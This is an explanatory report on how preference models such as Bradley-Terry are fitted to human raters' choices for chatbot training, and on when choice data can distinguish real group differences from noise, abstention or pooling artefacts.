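# Applying learned human preferences to new people and groups, and telling real differences from noise

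## Learning preferences from some people and applying them to others

A preference model is a rule that predicts which of two or more options a person will choose. Researchers fit the rule to choices that some people have made, then apply it to people who haven't been asked. Statisticians have long used such models in sport, psychology and the study of voting. AI companies now use them to train chatbots, so the judgements of a limited pool of raters (the people who compare or score answers) shape the answers everyone else gets. A model that fits the raters may not fit other people, which is known as the problem of transfer. Differences between groups can also be hard to interpret, because two groups can make different judgements even when they want the same things.

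Suppose a parent asks a chatbot what to do about a child's mild fever. The chatbot could give a direct reply, telling the parent to give fluids, let the child rest and check again in the morning, or a cautious one, telling the parent to call a doctor first. Researchers ask people from two groups which reply is better, and 60% of group A choose the direct one, compared with 45% of group B. Should the chatbot answer the two groups differently?

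### From choices to scores

Philosophers treat a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this person prefers X to Y", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). A person can also be indifferent, ranking X and Y equally, or have no ranking at all. A little thought would sometimes supply the missing ranking, but in other cases nothing would. For example, a person may be unable to say whether the loss of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. If a question allows only "X" or "Y" as an answer, people in all of these states have to pick one.

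Mentalists and behaviourists have long disagreed about whether preferences are distinct from choices. Mentalists hold that a preference is a state of mind, a choice is an action, and people's choices depend on their beliefs as well as their preferences. A parent who picks the cautious reply may want the same thing as the other parents but think fevers are more dangerous. Behaviourists, many of them economists, hold that a preference is only a summary of how someone chooses. They can still ask whether a pattern of choices is stable, but have little use for asking whether two people want different things or believe different things. Anyone who plans to act on a difference between groups needs to know whether it comes from wants or beliefs, and so needs something like the mentalist view.

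To predict choices, researchers give each option a score. The most common rule for doing so is the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, with scores that he called "playing strengths", and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount. If X has score s(X) and Y has score s(Y), the chance that a person chooses X is

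P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(X) − s(Y)))

If the direct reply scores 1.4 and the cautious reply 1.0, the difference is 0.4, and the predicted probability of choosing the direct reply is 1/(1 + e^−0.4), or 1/1.67, which is about 0.60 and matches group A. Group B's 45% corresponds to a difference of about −0.2. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten points to both scores leaves these probabilities unchanged, so we can infer only the differences between scores from people's choices. Fitting the model means searching for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. If a neural network computes the scores from the text of the question and the reply, the model can also score replies that no rater has seen.

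The formula cannot represent a cycle in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. It also gives the same score difference for two different situations. The 60% could mean that each member of group A would pick the direct reply six times in ten, or that six members in ten would always pick it and the other four never would. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish the two.

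Chatbot developers use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the process into three stages. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers that people have written. They then ask raters to compare pairs of the model's own answers and fit a preference model, called a reward model in this role, to the comparisons. Last, they adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point, since it might otherwise learn to produce answers that score well only because of flaws in the reward model. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model but keeps the Bradley-Terry formula.

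The usual version of this method assumes one score function for everybody. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, compare this to assuming a single user whose preferences are the population's average. If the researchers in the fever case recruit equal numbers from both groups and pool the answers, 52.5% choose the direct reply and it gets the higher score. If they recruit three people from group B for each one from group A, the share falls to about 49% and the cautious reply wins, even though nobody's preferences have changed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore warns against treating a pooled score as a neutral "human preference", because it is the product of an aggregation rule that depends in part on how the researchers sampled.

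### Three kinds of transfer

The easiest task for a preference model is predicting which replies a person it already covers will choose on new questions. For example, it might use a rater's choice of a direct reply about a fever to predict which reply she will choose about a tax form. The model has to learn what she responded to, which may have been brevity or being trusted to cope. Barreto and colleagues call success at this intra-user generalisation. Researchers can test it by holding back some of her choices and checking whether the model predicts them.

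Predicting the preferences of a new person from the same population, which Barreto and colleagues call inter-user generalisation, is harder. Even with group A's exact percentages, a model will be wrong about four in ten newcomers on the fever question unless it also has some information about each one, such as a few of their own choices. Testing this kind of prediction requires holding back all the answers from some people. A random split of the answers puts the same raters on both sides, so it tests only transfer to new questions, and a good result can hide poor predictions for new people.

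When researchers apply learned preferences to a new group, they can no longer assume that the new people come from the population they sampled. For example, a model fitted only to group A might predict that 60% of group B want the direct reply, when only 45% do. A chatbot that always replied directly because of this prediction would give 55% of group B the reply they would have turned down, which is worse than choosing at random. More data from group A would only make the 60% estimate more precise. Researchers would need to ask group B to find the error.

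### What a 15-point gap can mean

Whether group B needs a model of its own depends on why its answers differ, and there are at least seven candidate reasons.

A gap between two groups may be due to chance. If 24 of 40 people in one group choose an option and 18 of 40 in the other do, the gap is 15 percentage points. Two groups of that size with identical views would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in five. With 400 people in each group, they would do so less than once in ten thousand times. A larger fresh sample from the same groups therefore shows whether the gap was due to chance, because a chance gap shrinks towards zero and any other gap stays. Chance is more likely to mislead when researchers compare many groups and report the one that stands out. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* (Tanniou, van der Tweel and colleagues, 2016) cites a calculation for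 a trial that has detected the overall benefit of a treatment that helps everyone equally. The chance that at least one subgroup will nevertheless appear to do worse on the treatment is about 12% with six subgroups and about 27% with fifteen.

People also change their answers. Some changes are slips, such as a misclick or a misread instruction, which Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, separate from legitimate disagreement. Others arise because people form a judgement on the spot from whatever is on their minds. Random answering alone cannot explain the fever result, since it moves 60% towards 50% but never past it. A shared influence can explain it. If group B answered in a week when the news was full of meningitis, its members might lean towards the doctor and lean back a month later. Asking the same people the same question at another time can test for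 this. Rewording the question without changing its meaning is a further check, because answers based on surface cues tend to change with the wording.

Some raters have no opinion to give. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, borrow the survey researchers' term "non-attitude" for an answer that a person gives only because the task requires one. Imagine that 60 of every 100 people in group B have a view on fevers, and that 36 of those 60 choose the direct reply, which is 60%, the same share as in group A. The other 40 have no view and mostly click the top reply, which is the cautious one. Only 9 of them choose the direct reply, so the total for group B is 45 out of 100. Repeating the question would not identify the people without a view if they click the top reply every time. Swapping the order of the replies would help identify them, and so would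 a "no preference" button, although some who press it will have weighed the replies and found them equally good.

Asking raters again doesn't help either when the groups read the question differently. "Better" may mean more informative to one person and safer to another. Ghafouri and colleagues note that raters may take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or actionable, and that a rater can apply a private reading with perfect consistency. Survey researchers call such a difference in interpretation between groups a failure of measurement invariance. Interviews about what people took the word to mean can reveal it, as can a narrower question, such as "Which reply would you rather receive if this were your child?" If the gap between the groups closes under the narrower question, it was an artefact of the wording and not a difference in what people want.

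People who share every goal can still prefer different replies because they hold different beliefs about the facts. Members of group B may think that a mild fever often signals serious illness, or that a doctor will pick up the phone within minutes. Researchers can test for this by asking what people expect to happen after each reply, or by stipulating the consequences and asking again which reply they prefer. If the gap between the groups closes once both accept the same facts, it came from beliefs. The gap may still have been stable for years, and a model that ignored it would predict badly. How to respond to the gap depends on whether the belief is true. If doctors near group B really do answer at once, the cautious reply may suit group B better even though both groups want the same thing for their children.

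Who answers a survey can create an apparent difference between groups or hide a real one. Survey methodologists separate errors of representation, which concern the people a study reaches, from errors of measurement, which concern the gap between the researcher's concept and the recorded answers; *When survey science met web tracking* traces this scheme to Robert Groves and colleagues. If the researchers found group B through a hospital newsletter, their 45% describes the newsletter's readers, who may differ from the rest of the group. *Surveys in clinical research* gives three sources of such bias: a recruitment list that misses part of the population, reliance on volunteers or whoever is at hand, and refusals by people who differ from those who take part. Surveying four thousand more newsletter readers would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias. Researchers can check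 for this bias by recruiting a new sample another way, or by comparing the recruits with the whole group on age, parenthood and other traits that might matter. They can then reweight the answers to correct for any mismatch, but only on traits that somebody recorded.

The remaining explanation is a real difference in what people want. Perhaps members of group A like to handle minor illness themselves, while members of group B want a professional to share the responsibility. Such a gap should remain after all the checks above, but that is weak evidence if the checks were weak. Correctly predicting the groups' other choices would be better evidence. If group B wants shared responsibility, its members should also favour replies that send them to a lawyer or an accountant, and should ring the doctor more readily when a child is ill. More than one explanation can be true, with part of the 15 points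 due to the newsletter and part to what people want.

### Persistent differences and critical differences

A persistent difference between people is one that remains when researchers ask each of them again. Saravanan and colleagues quantify it as the variance across people in each person's average answer to a question. Persistence rules out momentary wavering, but the difference could still reflect a lasting misreading or false belief, and it does not show that anyone should get a different reply.

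In this report, a critical difference is a persistent difference in what people want that changes which option is best for them. This is a working definition, not an established term.

A persistent difference between groups may not change which reply is best for each group. If 90% of one group and 60% of another prefer the direct reply, and each person always gives the same answer, the gap is 30 points, twice as wide as in the original case. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the score differences are 2.2 and 0.4. Yet most people in both groups prefer the direct reply, so choosing a reply for each group still means sending everybody the direct one. If the groups are of equal size, that suits 75% of people. In the original case, one reply for everybody suits 52.5%, while a reply for each group suits 57.5%. Knowing someone's group therefore helps only in the case with the smaller gap, and the gain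 there is only five points.

When 60% of a group prefer the direct reply and everyone gets it, the other 40% get a reply they did not want. If their answers are stable, each of them differs critically from the people who prefer the direct reply. Barreto and colleagues show that choosing a reply after learning who the user is does at least as well on average as choosing beforehand, and does better when the best reply varies from user to user. Percentages also treat all preferences as equally strong. If the direct reply mildly pleases 60% of a group and badly frightens the rest, the percentages don't settle which reply is best for the group, and somebody has to decide how much weight to give the fright.

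Medical statisticians have made the same distinction for longer. They call an interaction quantitative when a treatment helps every subgroup but by different amounts, and qualitative when it helps one subgroup but does nothing for another, or harms it. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* gives tamoxifen as an example of a quantitative interaction, because it helps patients with either oestrogen-receptor-positive or oestrogen-receptor-negative early breast cancer, but helps the first group more. A critical difference corresponds to a qualitative interaction in the stricter sense that a different option is best for each subgroup.

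It is hard to tell whether such apparent reversals are real, even with good data. Tanniou and colleagues describe a trial of the heart drug metoprolol in 3,991 patients, which the investigators stopped early because the drug was saving lives. Outside the United States, patients on the drug died at 0.55 times the rate of patients on placebo. Among American patients the ratio was 1.05, which meant no benefit, and a statistical test suggested that chance would rarely produce such a large difference. But the analysts had made the comparison only after seeing the results. The drug's American label reports the weaker effect on deaths among American patients and adds that "it is not known whether these represent true differences or chance effects".

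## Mathematical results: when choice data can separate real differences from noise

A larger trial might have settled whether metoprolol works less well in American patients. Adding more raters can't settle some questions about preferences, because two very different populations can produce exactly the same answers. Statisticians call a quantity "identified" if unlimited data of a given kind would be enough to work out its value. Whether researchers can identify real disagreement between people depends on what they record with each answer as well as on how many answers they collect.

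### Three quantities behind one percentage

Saravanan and colleagues give each answer a number. On the fever question, +1 would stand for preferring the direct reply, −1 for preferring the cautious one, and 0 for having no strict preference, whether because the person finds the replies equally good, cannot compare them or refuses to choose. Each person has an average answer, m, between −1 and +1. Someone who prefers the direct reply on 60% of occasions and the cautious reply on the other 40% has an m of 0.2. Three quantities then describe a population's answers to one question:

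- the average direction, μ, which is the mean of m across people
- the persistent disagreement, τ, which is the variance of m across people
- the share of answers with no strict preference, α

If everyone has the same m, τ is 0. If half the people always prefer one reply and half always prefer the other, τ is 1, its maximum.

A form that accepts only two answers hides the zeros. Saravanan and colleagues assume that a person with no preference flips a fair coin, which is a generous assumption, since a fair coin leaves the average direction undisturbed. The share of people choosing the direct reply is then (1 + μ)/2, so group A's 60% means that μ is 0.2. The theorem is that anonymous forced choices fix nothing else. Any values of α and τ fit the data equally well as long as

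α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

For group A, the share with no strict preference could be anything from 0 to 80%. If that share is 0, the persistent disagreement could be anything from 0 to 0.96.

The proof first shows that α and τ can never fall outside these limits. If a person has no preference on a given fraction of occasions, their average answer can be no further from zero than the remaining fraction. Averaging this over everybody gives the limit on α. Squaring a number between −1 and +1 never moves it further from zero, so the same ceiling applies to m². The average of m² equals μ² + τ, which gives the limit on τ. Saravanan and colleagues then construct a population for every combination within the limits. τ is 0 in a population of identical people, and it is largest in a population where some people always choose the direct reply, some always choose the cautious one and the rest never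 have a preference. Blending these two populations in different proportions produces every value of τ in between, while μ and α stay the same.

A 50/50 split can hide differences between populations. The populations below all split evenly on the form, but they respond differently when researchers ask the same question twice or add a "no preference" button.

| Population | Forced choice | Same person asked twice | With a "no preference" button |
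|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers evenly between the replies | 50/50 | Answers differ half the time | 50/50, and nobody presses it |
| Half always want the direct reply, half always want the cautious one | 50/50 | Answers never differ | 50/50, and nobody presses it |
| Nobody has a preference | 50/50 | Answers differ half the time | Everybody presses it |

A chatbot developer would want to treat these populations differently. She would average away wavering as noise, consider giving people different replies if they were stably divided, and might ask a better question if they had no preference. Saravanan and colleagues prove that any rule for telling two such populations apart using only anonymous forced choices will be wrong at least half the time for at least one of them, however many answers she collects. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee,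 Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) take a different approach and reach a compatible result. They show that pairwise data encode the probability of each choice for each pair, regardless of how that probability arose.

Researchers can conclude less if they can't assume that undecided people choose as if by flipping a fair coin. In the earlier version of group B, 40 in 100 people have no view, 36 prefer the direct reply and 24 prefer the cautious one. The true average direction, μ, is therefore 0.12, which leans towards the direct reply. But the researchers saw only 45% choose that reply, which gives an average of −0.10. If they don't know how undecided people click, they can conclude only that μ lies within α of the observed average. Here α is 0.4, so the population could lean either way.

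### What asking twice adds

Researchers can measure persistent disagreement by asking the same people the same question again. If answers are coded as +1 and −1, the product of two answers is +1 when they agree and −1 when they differ. The chance that they differ is therefore (1 − average product)/2.

For two people picked at random, the average product is μ², because their answers are independent. For one person answering twice, it is that person's m², and the average of m² across people is μ² + τ. Subtracting one rate of disagreement from the other gives

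(1 − μ²)/2 − (1 − μ² − τ)/2 = τ/2

So persistent disagreement, τ, is twice the difference between how often two people disagree and how often one person contradicts their own earlier answer. If two random people disagree 50% of the time and a person contradicts their earlier answer 15% of the time, τ is 2 × (0.50 − 0.15), or 0.70. If people contradicted themselves as often as they disagreed with each other, τ would be 0 and the whole 50% would be noise.

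A value of 0.70 still does not fully describe the population, because different populations can produce it. In one, half the people choose the direct reply 92% of the time and the other half choose it 8% of the time. In another, 70% of people have fixed views, evenly divided, and the other 30% choose at random. Both populations give 50% disagreement between people and 15% within a person. Asking everyone a third time would not distinguish them. With four answers from each person, 71% of people in the first population would answer the same way every time, compared with 74% in the second, so a large enough study could distinguish them.

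The two-answer estimate needs a moderate amount of data. With 400 people answering twice, the 95% margin of error around 0.70 is about 0.07. Saravanan and colleagues also give much larger sample sizes that guarantee a correct decision between averaging, personalising and asking again. If τ and α each lie at least 0.1 from the thresholds that separate the decisions, 95% confidence on one question requires about 15,300 repeated pairs of answers, 61,300 single forced choices and 960 answers with a "no preference" button. Their formula covers the worst case, and their simulations needed much less data. With 512 forced choices per question and at most 64 answers of each other kind, a rule that used both repeats and the button reliably picked the right decision. Rules without repeats or without the button did not reliably distinguish two of the three cases.

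The repeat formula also assumes that a person's second answer is a fresh draw, unaffected by the first, and this assumption is easy to break. In the population where everyone wavers evenly, there is no persistent disagreement and the true τ is 0. Suppose 70% of these people remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent, while the other 30% answer afresh and half of them change their answer. Self-disagreement is then 15%, and the formula gives 0.70. A longer gap between the questions reduces the effect of memory but gives people time to change their minds for good reasons. The formula counts those changes as noise, so it understates how much people disagreed at any one time.

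Fixed habits cause a different error, and its direction depends on how researchers arrange the options. Suppose that of 100 people, 35 always want the direct reply, 35 always want the cautious one, and 30 always click the option on the left.

- If the direct reply is on the left both times, nobody ever changes an answer, and the formula gives a τ of 0.91.
- If the replies always swap sides between the two showings, all 30 left-clickers contradict themselves, and the formula gives 0.40.
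- If a coin toss decides the order afresh at each showing, the left-clickers look like people choosing at random, and the formula gives 0.70.

Only the coin toss gives the right figure, because it turns the habit into noise. If someone consistently misreads the question, no reordering can correct for it, and the misreading adds to τ just as a difference in values does.

### When noise looks like taste

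Two groups can want the same things but differ in how consistently they choose. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) uses a version of the Bradley-Terry formula that multiplies the score gap by a number, b. A larger b means less noise. If two groups have identical tastes and X scores 1 point higher than the alternative, a group with a b of 2 chooses X 88% of the time, and a group with a b of 0.5 chooses it 62% of the time. The group with the lower b may have been more tired, or paid less per question.

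Nobody can recover b from such choices, because b appears only multiplied by the gap. A gap of 4 with a b of 0.5 also gives 88%. This makes it hard to compare scores from preference models fitted to each group separately, since scores four times as large may reflect stronger preferences or more careful answers.

Comparing several attributes of the options helps separate real differences from noise. Suppose researchers describe each reply to the worried parent by its brevity, its warmth and whether it advises calling a doctor, then estimate how much weight each group puts on each attribute. Group A's weights are 2.0, 1.2 and −0.8. If another group's weights are 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, each is a quarter of group A's, and extra noise explains the whole difference. If the weights are instead 0.5, 0.3 and +0.8, no single multiplier fits, because it would have to be a quarter for brevity and minus one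 for advice to call a doctor. Noise can shrink a preference towards indifference but cannot reverse it, so the groups must differ in how they respond to being sent to a doctor.

Estimated weights are never exactly proportional, even when the true weights are, so researchers need a statistical test. They can fit one model in which the second group's weights are all the same multiple of the first group's, and another in which all weights are free. If the freer model fits better by more than chance would produce, the tastes differ. Failing to find a difference is weaker evidence of shared tastes when samples are small, because almost any weights will then look roughly proportional.

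When two groups have proportional weights, the noisier group may be choosing carelessly, or its members may choose just as carefully but care less about everything. Both explanations produce the same figures. Under either one, the two groups rank every reply in the same order, so there is no critical difference between them on average.

A divided group can also look like a noisy one. Suppose three quarters of a group share group A's weights and one quarter have exactly the opposite weights. On a pair where group A chooses X 88% of the time, this group chooses it 69% of the time, much as a group with noisier answers would. Asking each person the same question twice again helps tell the two apart. People contradict themselves 43% of the time if everyone chooses X with a probability of 69%, but only 21% of the time if the group is divided, because each member is then as consistent as a member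 of group A.

Noise can also vary from pair to pair, because some options are hard to compare. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, describes an experiment with snacks in which 84% of choices favoured KitKat over M&M's, 58% favoured M&M's over fruit snacks, and 61% favoured KitKat over fruit snacks. No single set of scores fits these results, because if KitKat beats M&M's and M&M's beat fruit snacks, KitKat should beat fruit snacks more than 84% of the time. The reason may be that chocolate and fruit are hard to compare, but a population of perfectly consistent people can produce the same percentages if 61% of them prefer KitKat to fruit snacks and the other 39% rank fruit snacks first.

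Some patterns fit only one of these explanations. Suppose 90% choose A over B, 90% choose B over C, and 60% choose A over C. If everyone had a fixed ranking, at least 80% would rank A above B and B above C, and therefore A above C. A mixture of fixed rankings cannot explain the 60%, but a single hard comparison can. Suppose instead that two thirds choose A over B, two thirds choose B over C, and two thirds choose C over A. No single person with a consistent ranking would produce this cycle, however hard the comparisons, but three equal groups with different rankings would. Si applied a test built on such patterns to the snack data and to judgements of how similar images look. In both cases, differences between people explained the results well without any hard comparisons. Anonymous data can therefore sometimes show that people differ, provided the data cover several linked pairs and each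 person's choices follow a consistent ranking.

### Hidden types and the third option

Researchers often suspect that a population contains a few types of people but don't know who belongs to which type. A mixture of Bradley-Terry models gives each type its own scores for the options. With two types, the share of people who choose X over Y is the first type's fraction of the population times its probability of choosing X, plus the same product for the second type. Fang and colleagues call such mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze". The question is whether the shares for all the pairs determine each type's scores and its fraction of the population.

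*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that when each person makes only one comparison, the percentages choosing each reply generally do not reveal how preferences differ across the population. The paper assumes that each person scores a reply by adding up its attributes with personal weights. Suppose half the population has one set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite weights. If people in one half choose reply X over reply Y with 80% probability, people in the other half choose X with 20% probability, so the overall figure is 50%, as it is for every other pair. It stays at 50% if everyone's weights are multiplied by ten or set to zero, so the percentages cannot distinguish a sharply divided population from an indifferent one.

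The same cancellation can occur inside a larger population. If two members with opposite weights are replaced by two others whose weights are also opposite, but different from the first pair's, the percentage of people choosing each option stays the same in every pairwise comparison. Researchers who allow for any possible distribution of preferences can therefore never rule out such swaps from one anonymous comparison per person.

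In *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove a positive result for exactly two types. If there are at least five options and researchers know the percentage for every pair, those percentages determine the scores and sizes of both types, though not which type to call the first. This holds for almost every possible pair of types, meaning that the exceptions have measure zero, just as a line drawn on a sheet of paper has no area.

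Counting equations and unknowns helps explain why the result starts at five options. Each pair of options gives one equation. Four options give six equations, but two types of people have seven unknowns: three free scores each, plus the size of one type. Five options give ten equations and nine unknowns. Having enough equations does not guarantee a unique solution, so Zhang and colleagues turned the problem into a system of polynomial equations and showed that if one suitably ordinary example has a unique solution, then almost all cases do. They found such an example by computer, then extended the result to more options one at a time. Earlier proofs for related models mostly relied on several comparisons known to come from the same type of person.

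The evenly divided population with opposite weights is one of the exceptions. Real populations are unlikely to match it exactly, but they can come close. If the two types make up 51% and 49% of the population, and each person picks their preferred reply 88% of the time, the larger group's preferred reply gets 50.8% of the choices. Researchers would need about 17,000 answers just to distinguish that from an even split, before trying to work out what the two types want. Zhang and colleagues deliberately set such problems aside by assuming that the percentages are known exactly.

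Offering three options instead of two removes the cancellation. We can show why by extending an example that Zhang and colleagues give for pairs. Suppose the worried parent could receive a short direct reply, a long direct reply or a cautious one. A Bradley-Terry score can also be written as a strength, so that the chance of choosing an option is its strength divided by the total strength of the options offered. Suppose also that there are two populations, and that the cautious reply has a strength of 1 for everybody in both.

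In one population, people are divided over directness, with half giving both direct replies a strength of 4 and half giving both ¼. In the other, people are divided over length, with half giving the short direct reply 4 and the long one ¼, and half doing the reverse. Everyone gives the cautious reply a strength of 1. Every pair of replies splits 50/50 in both populations. But when people choose one favourite from all three, the cautious reply gets 39% in the population divided over directness and 19% in the one divided over length. It would get 33% in an indifferent population.

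The shape of the choice curve explains this. With two equally popular options, a person who loves one adds as much to its share as a person who hates it takes away, so the strength of feeling cancels out. With three, each option starts at a third, and a person who loves one can add up to two thirds while a person who hates it can take away only one third. A wider spread of feeling therefore changes the totals.

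Chidambaram and colleagues restate a theorem that Jeremy Fox and colleagues proved in 2012, which makes this general. One choice from three or more options per person, with no record of who chose, is enough to recover the whole distribution of weights across an unlimited population. The theorem has four conditions:

- each choice set contains at least three options
- the attributes of the options vary freely over a range that includes zero
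- which options people see does not depend on their preferences
- extreme weights are rare enough for the distribution's averages, variances and higher moments to determine it

A full ranking of the three is unnecessary, since the favourite alone will do.

Simulations support the theorem, though the gain in accuracy was modest. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated people with three personality types, two of them exact opposites, and had each person make one choice from a set of phrases. With two phrases in the set, their method predicted the preferences of the two opposite types with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy. With three phrases, it reached 58.4% for both, while accuracy for the third type fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained with everyone's type known reached between 71% and 77%, so the method still missed most of the possible improvement.

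Real people may also break the rule that links three-way choices to strengths. Under that rule, adding an option never changes the relative popularity of the others. Fang and colleagues mention the standard red bus/blue bus counterexample. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus. If a blue bus is added to the route, the rule predicts that she will drive only a third of the time, although nothing about driving has changed. Two direct replies that differ only in length could be like the two buses, so a shift in the cautious reply's share might come from near-duplicates among the options rather than from hidden types.

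### How many repeats are enough

Two answers from each person are enough to show how much people disagree, but not to rank options by average value. Suppose six people in ten prefer the direct reply by 0.2 on some scale of value, and four in ten prefer the cautious reply by 0.5. The cautious reply is worth 0.08 more on average. Yet with little noise (b = 10), people still choose the direct reply 53% of the time. Collecting single answers from more people would only make the estimate of that 53% more precise. One problem with ignoring hidden types is that the more popular option can be ranked above the one with the higher average value.

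Aiyer and Shao ask how many times researchers must put the same comparison to the same person to get the ranking right. The obvious method is to use each person's repeated answers to estimate the gap between how much they value the two options, clip any estimate outside the possible range to the nearest limit, and average the results. Clipping introduces a bias, because a person whose true gap is at the top of the range can get an estimate that is too low but never one that is too high. Adding people does not remove this bias, and adding repeats reduces it only slowly. To separate two options whose average values differ by a small amount, this method needs a number of repeats that grows at least as fast as one over the square of that difference.

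A better method uses the fact that a person's gap is proportional to the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is their probability of choosing the first option. This logarithm equals an endless sum:

(p − (1 − p)) + (p² − (1 − p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1 − p)³)/3 + …

Estimating p² without bias takes two answers from the same person, estimating p³ takes three, and so on. With d answers, researchers can estimate the first d terms without bias, and the sum of the remaining terms shrinks exponentially as d grows. The number of repeats therefore needs to grow only with the logarithm of one over the difference. If the difference falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the obvious method needs about a hundred times as many repeats, while this method needs about twice as many. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this logarithmic rate in the worst case. They also give a randomised method that uses a small, constant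 number of repeats per person on average, though it occasionally needs many.

Even with repeats, the better method needs a number of sampled people and tasks that grows with one over the square of the difference. It also assumes that b is known and the same for everybody. If some people answer more carefully than others, their care will look like strong preferences in the estimates. Existing datasets rarely contain even a few repeats. Aiyer and Shao cite the January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. It had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

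### Why the theorems do not contradict each other

Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous pairs cannot reveal persistent disagreement, while Zhang and colleagues recover two hidden types from anonymous pairs. Both results can hold because the theorems rest on different assumptions.

| Result | Is the rater's identity recorded? | Answers per person | Other main assumptions | What researchers can recover |
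|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saravanan and colleagues, forced choices | No | One | Undecided people flip a fair coin | Average direction only |
| Saravanan and colleagues, repeats | Yes, for the repeats | Two on the same question | Second answer independent of the first, given the person; fair coin | Average direction and persistent disagreement |
| Saravanan and colleagues, abstentions | No | One, with a "no preference" option | People without a preference use the option | Average direction and share with no preference |
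| Chidambaram and colleagues, pairs | No | One choice from two | Weighted attributes; any spread of weights | Not the spread of weights |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | One choice from two | Exactly two types, each Bradley-Terry; five or more options | Both types' scores and sizes, with rare exceptions |
| Chidambaram and colleagues, three options | No | One choice from three or more | Weighted attributes; varied options assigned regardless of taste; few extreme weights | The whole spread of weights |
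| Chidambaram and colleagues, many pairs | Yes | At least as many varied pairs as there are weights | Weighted attributes; the person's choice probabilities are known | That person's weights |
| Aiyer and Shao | Yes, within each task | Repeats growing with the logarithm of one over the smallest difference | Bradley-Terry choices with known noise | Ranking by average value |

Saravanan and colleagues treat each question separately and assume nothing about how a person's answers to different questions are related. Zhang and colleagues assume that one set of scores governs all of a type's choices, which supplies information that would otherwise have to come from repeating a question. If their model is wrong, for example because there are really three types or because some pairs are harder to compare than others, the fitted model may describe two types that do not exist.

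Chidambaram and colleagues allow any spread of preferences, so they must account for every population that the swaps described above could produce. In a population with exactly two types, such a swap usually creates extra types, which the assumption forbids. Pairwise comparisons can therefore fail in general but succeed for nearly all two-type populations. The three-option theorem also allows any spread of preferences, but it requires a different kind of answer.

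The result for many pairs per person assumes that the person's choice probability for each pair is known, but a single answer is not enough to estimate that probability. For a reward model with thousands of weights, no rater could give enough answers.

### What a dataset has to record

The easiest addition to a dataset is a code that links all of one rater's answers without naming the person. Without it, researchers cannot calculate how often raters disagree with themselves, even if some people answered the same question twice. The dataset should also record the time of each answer and which option appeared on which side, so that analysts can check whether raters remembered their earlier answers or had habits such as always clicking left.

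Only some questions need repeats. Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting ordinary forced choices for most of the data and repeats for a smaller subset used for calibration. Repeating a question after a delay, with the order of the replies randomized again, brings the rater's second answer closer to the independent answer that the formula requires.

A "no preference" button measures α directly. Two buttons, "equally good" and "I can't compare these", are better because a single button merges ties with comparisons people cannot make. If raters also see the buttons on repeated questions, researchers can learn whether the same people abstain each time, and whether those who abstain often also lean towards one reply when they do choose. Fang and colleagues list extensions of the Bradley-Terry model that allow ties, so analysts can keep these answers.

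Finally, some questions should offer three or more replies and ask for a favourite or a ranking. A ranking of three also shows which choices came from the same person, even if the dataset records nothing else about them. The replies should vary widely and be randomly assigned to people. On a chatbot platform where users write their own questions, people with different tastes see different replies, so the three-option theorem no longer applies.

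## Mathematical results: what happens when people who differ are pooled

Most preference datasets have no repeats, no "no preference" button and no rater codes. When developers pool the choices, they fit one set of scores to everyone. Suppose 60% of people prefer reply A by 2 units on the Bradley-Terry scale, and 40% prefer reply B by 4. The larger group chooses A 88% of the time and the smaller group chooses it 2% of the time, so A gets about 54% of all choices. A pooled Bradley-Terry model gives A a score advantage of 0.14, although nobody has that preference. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, say that the scores belong to a "mythical user".

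The pooled model can pick the reply with the lower average utility, meaning the one people value less on average, as the previous section showed. Here A's average advantage is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4, or −0.4, so B is worth more even though the model picks A. This happens because the S-shaped curve is nearly flat at its ends, so making a strong preference stronger barely changes A's share. If the smaller group preferred B by 100 units instead of 4, A's share would fall only from 53.6% to 52.8%. Strength matters more when people waver, so if the larger group preferred A by 1 unit instead of 2, A's share would drop to 45% and the pooled model would pick B.

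### Comparing units between people

The result favoring B comes from adding up different people's preferences, which assumes that a unit means the same for each of them. But we cannot use choices alone to separate the size of a gap from b, the multiplier for consistency, and Liu and colleagues describe models in which b varies from rater to rater. If people in the smaller group preferred B by only 1 unit but had a b of 4, they would still pick B 98% of the time, but A would be ahead by 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8.

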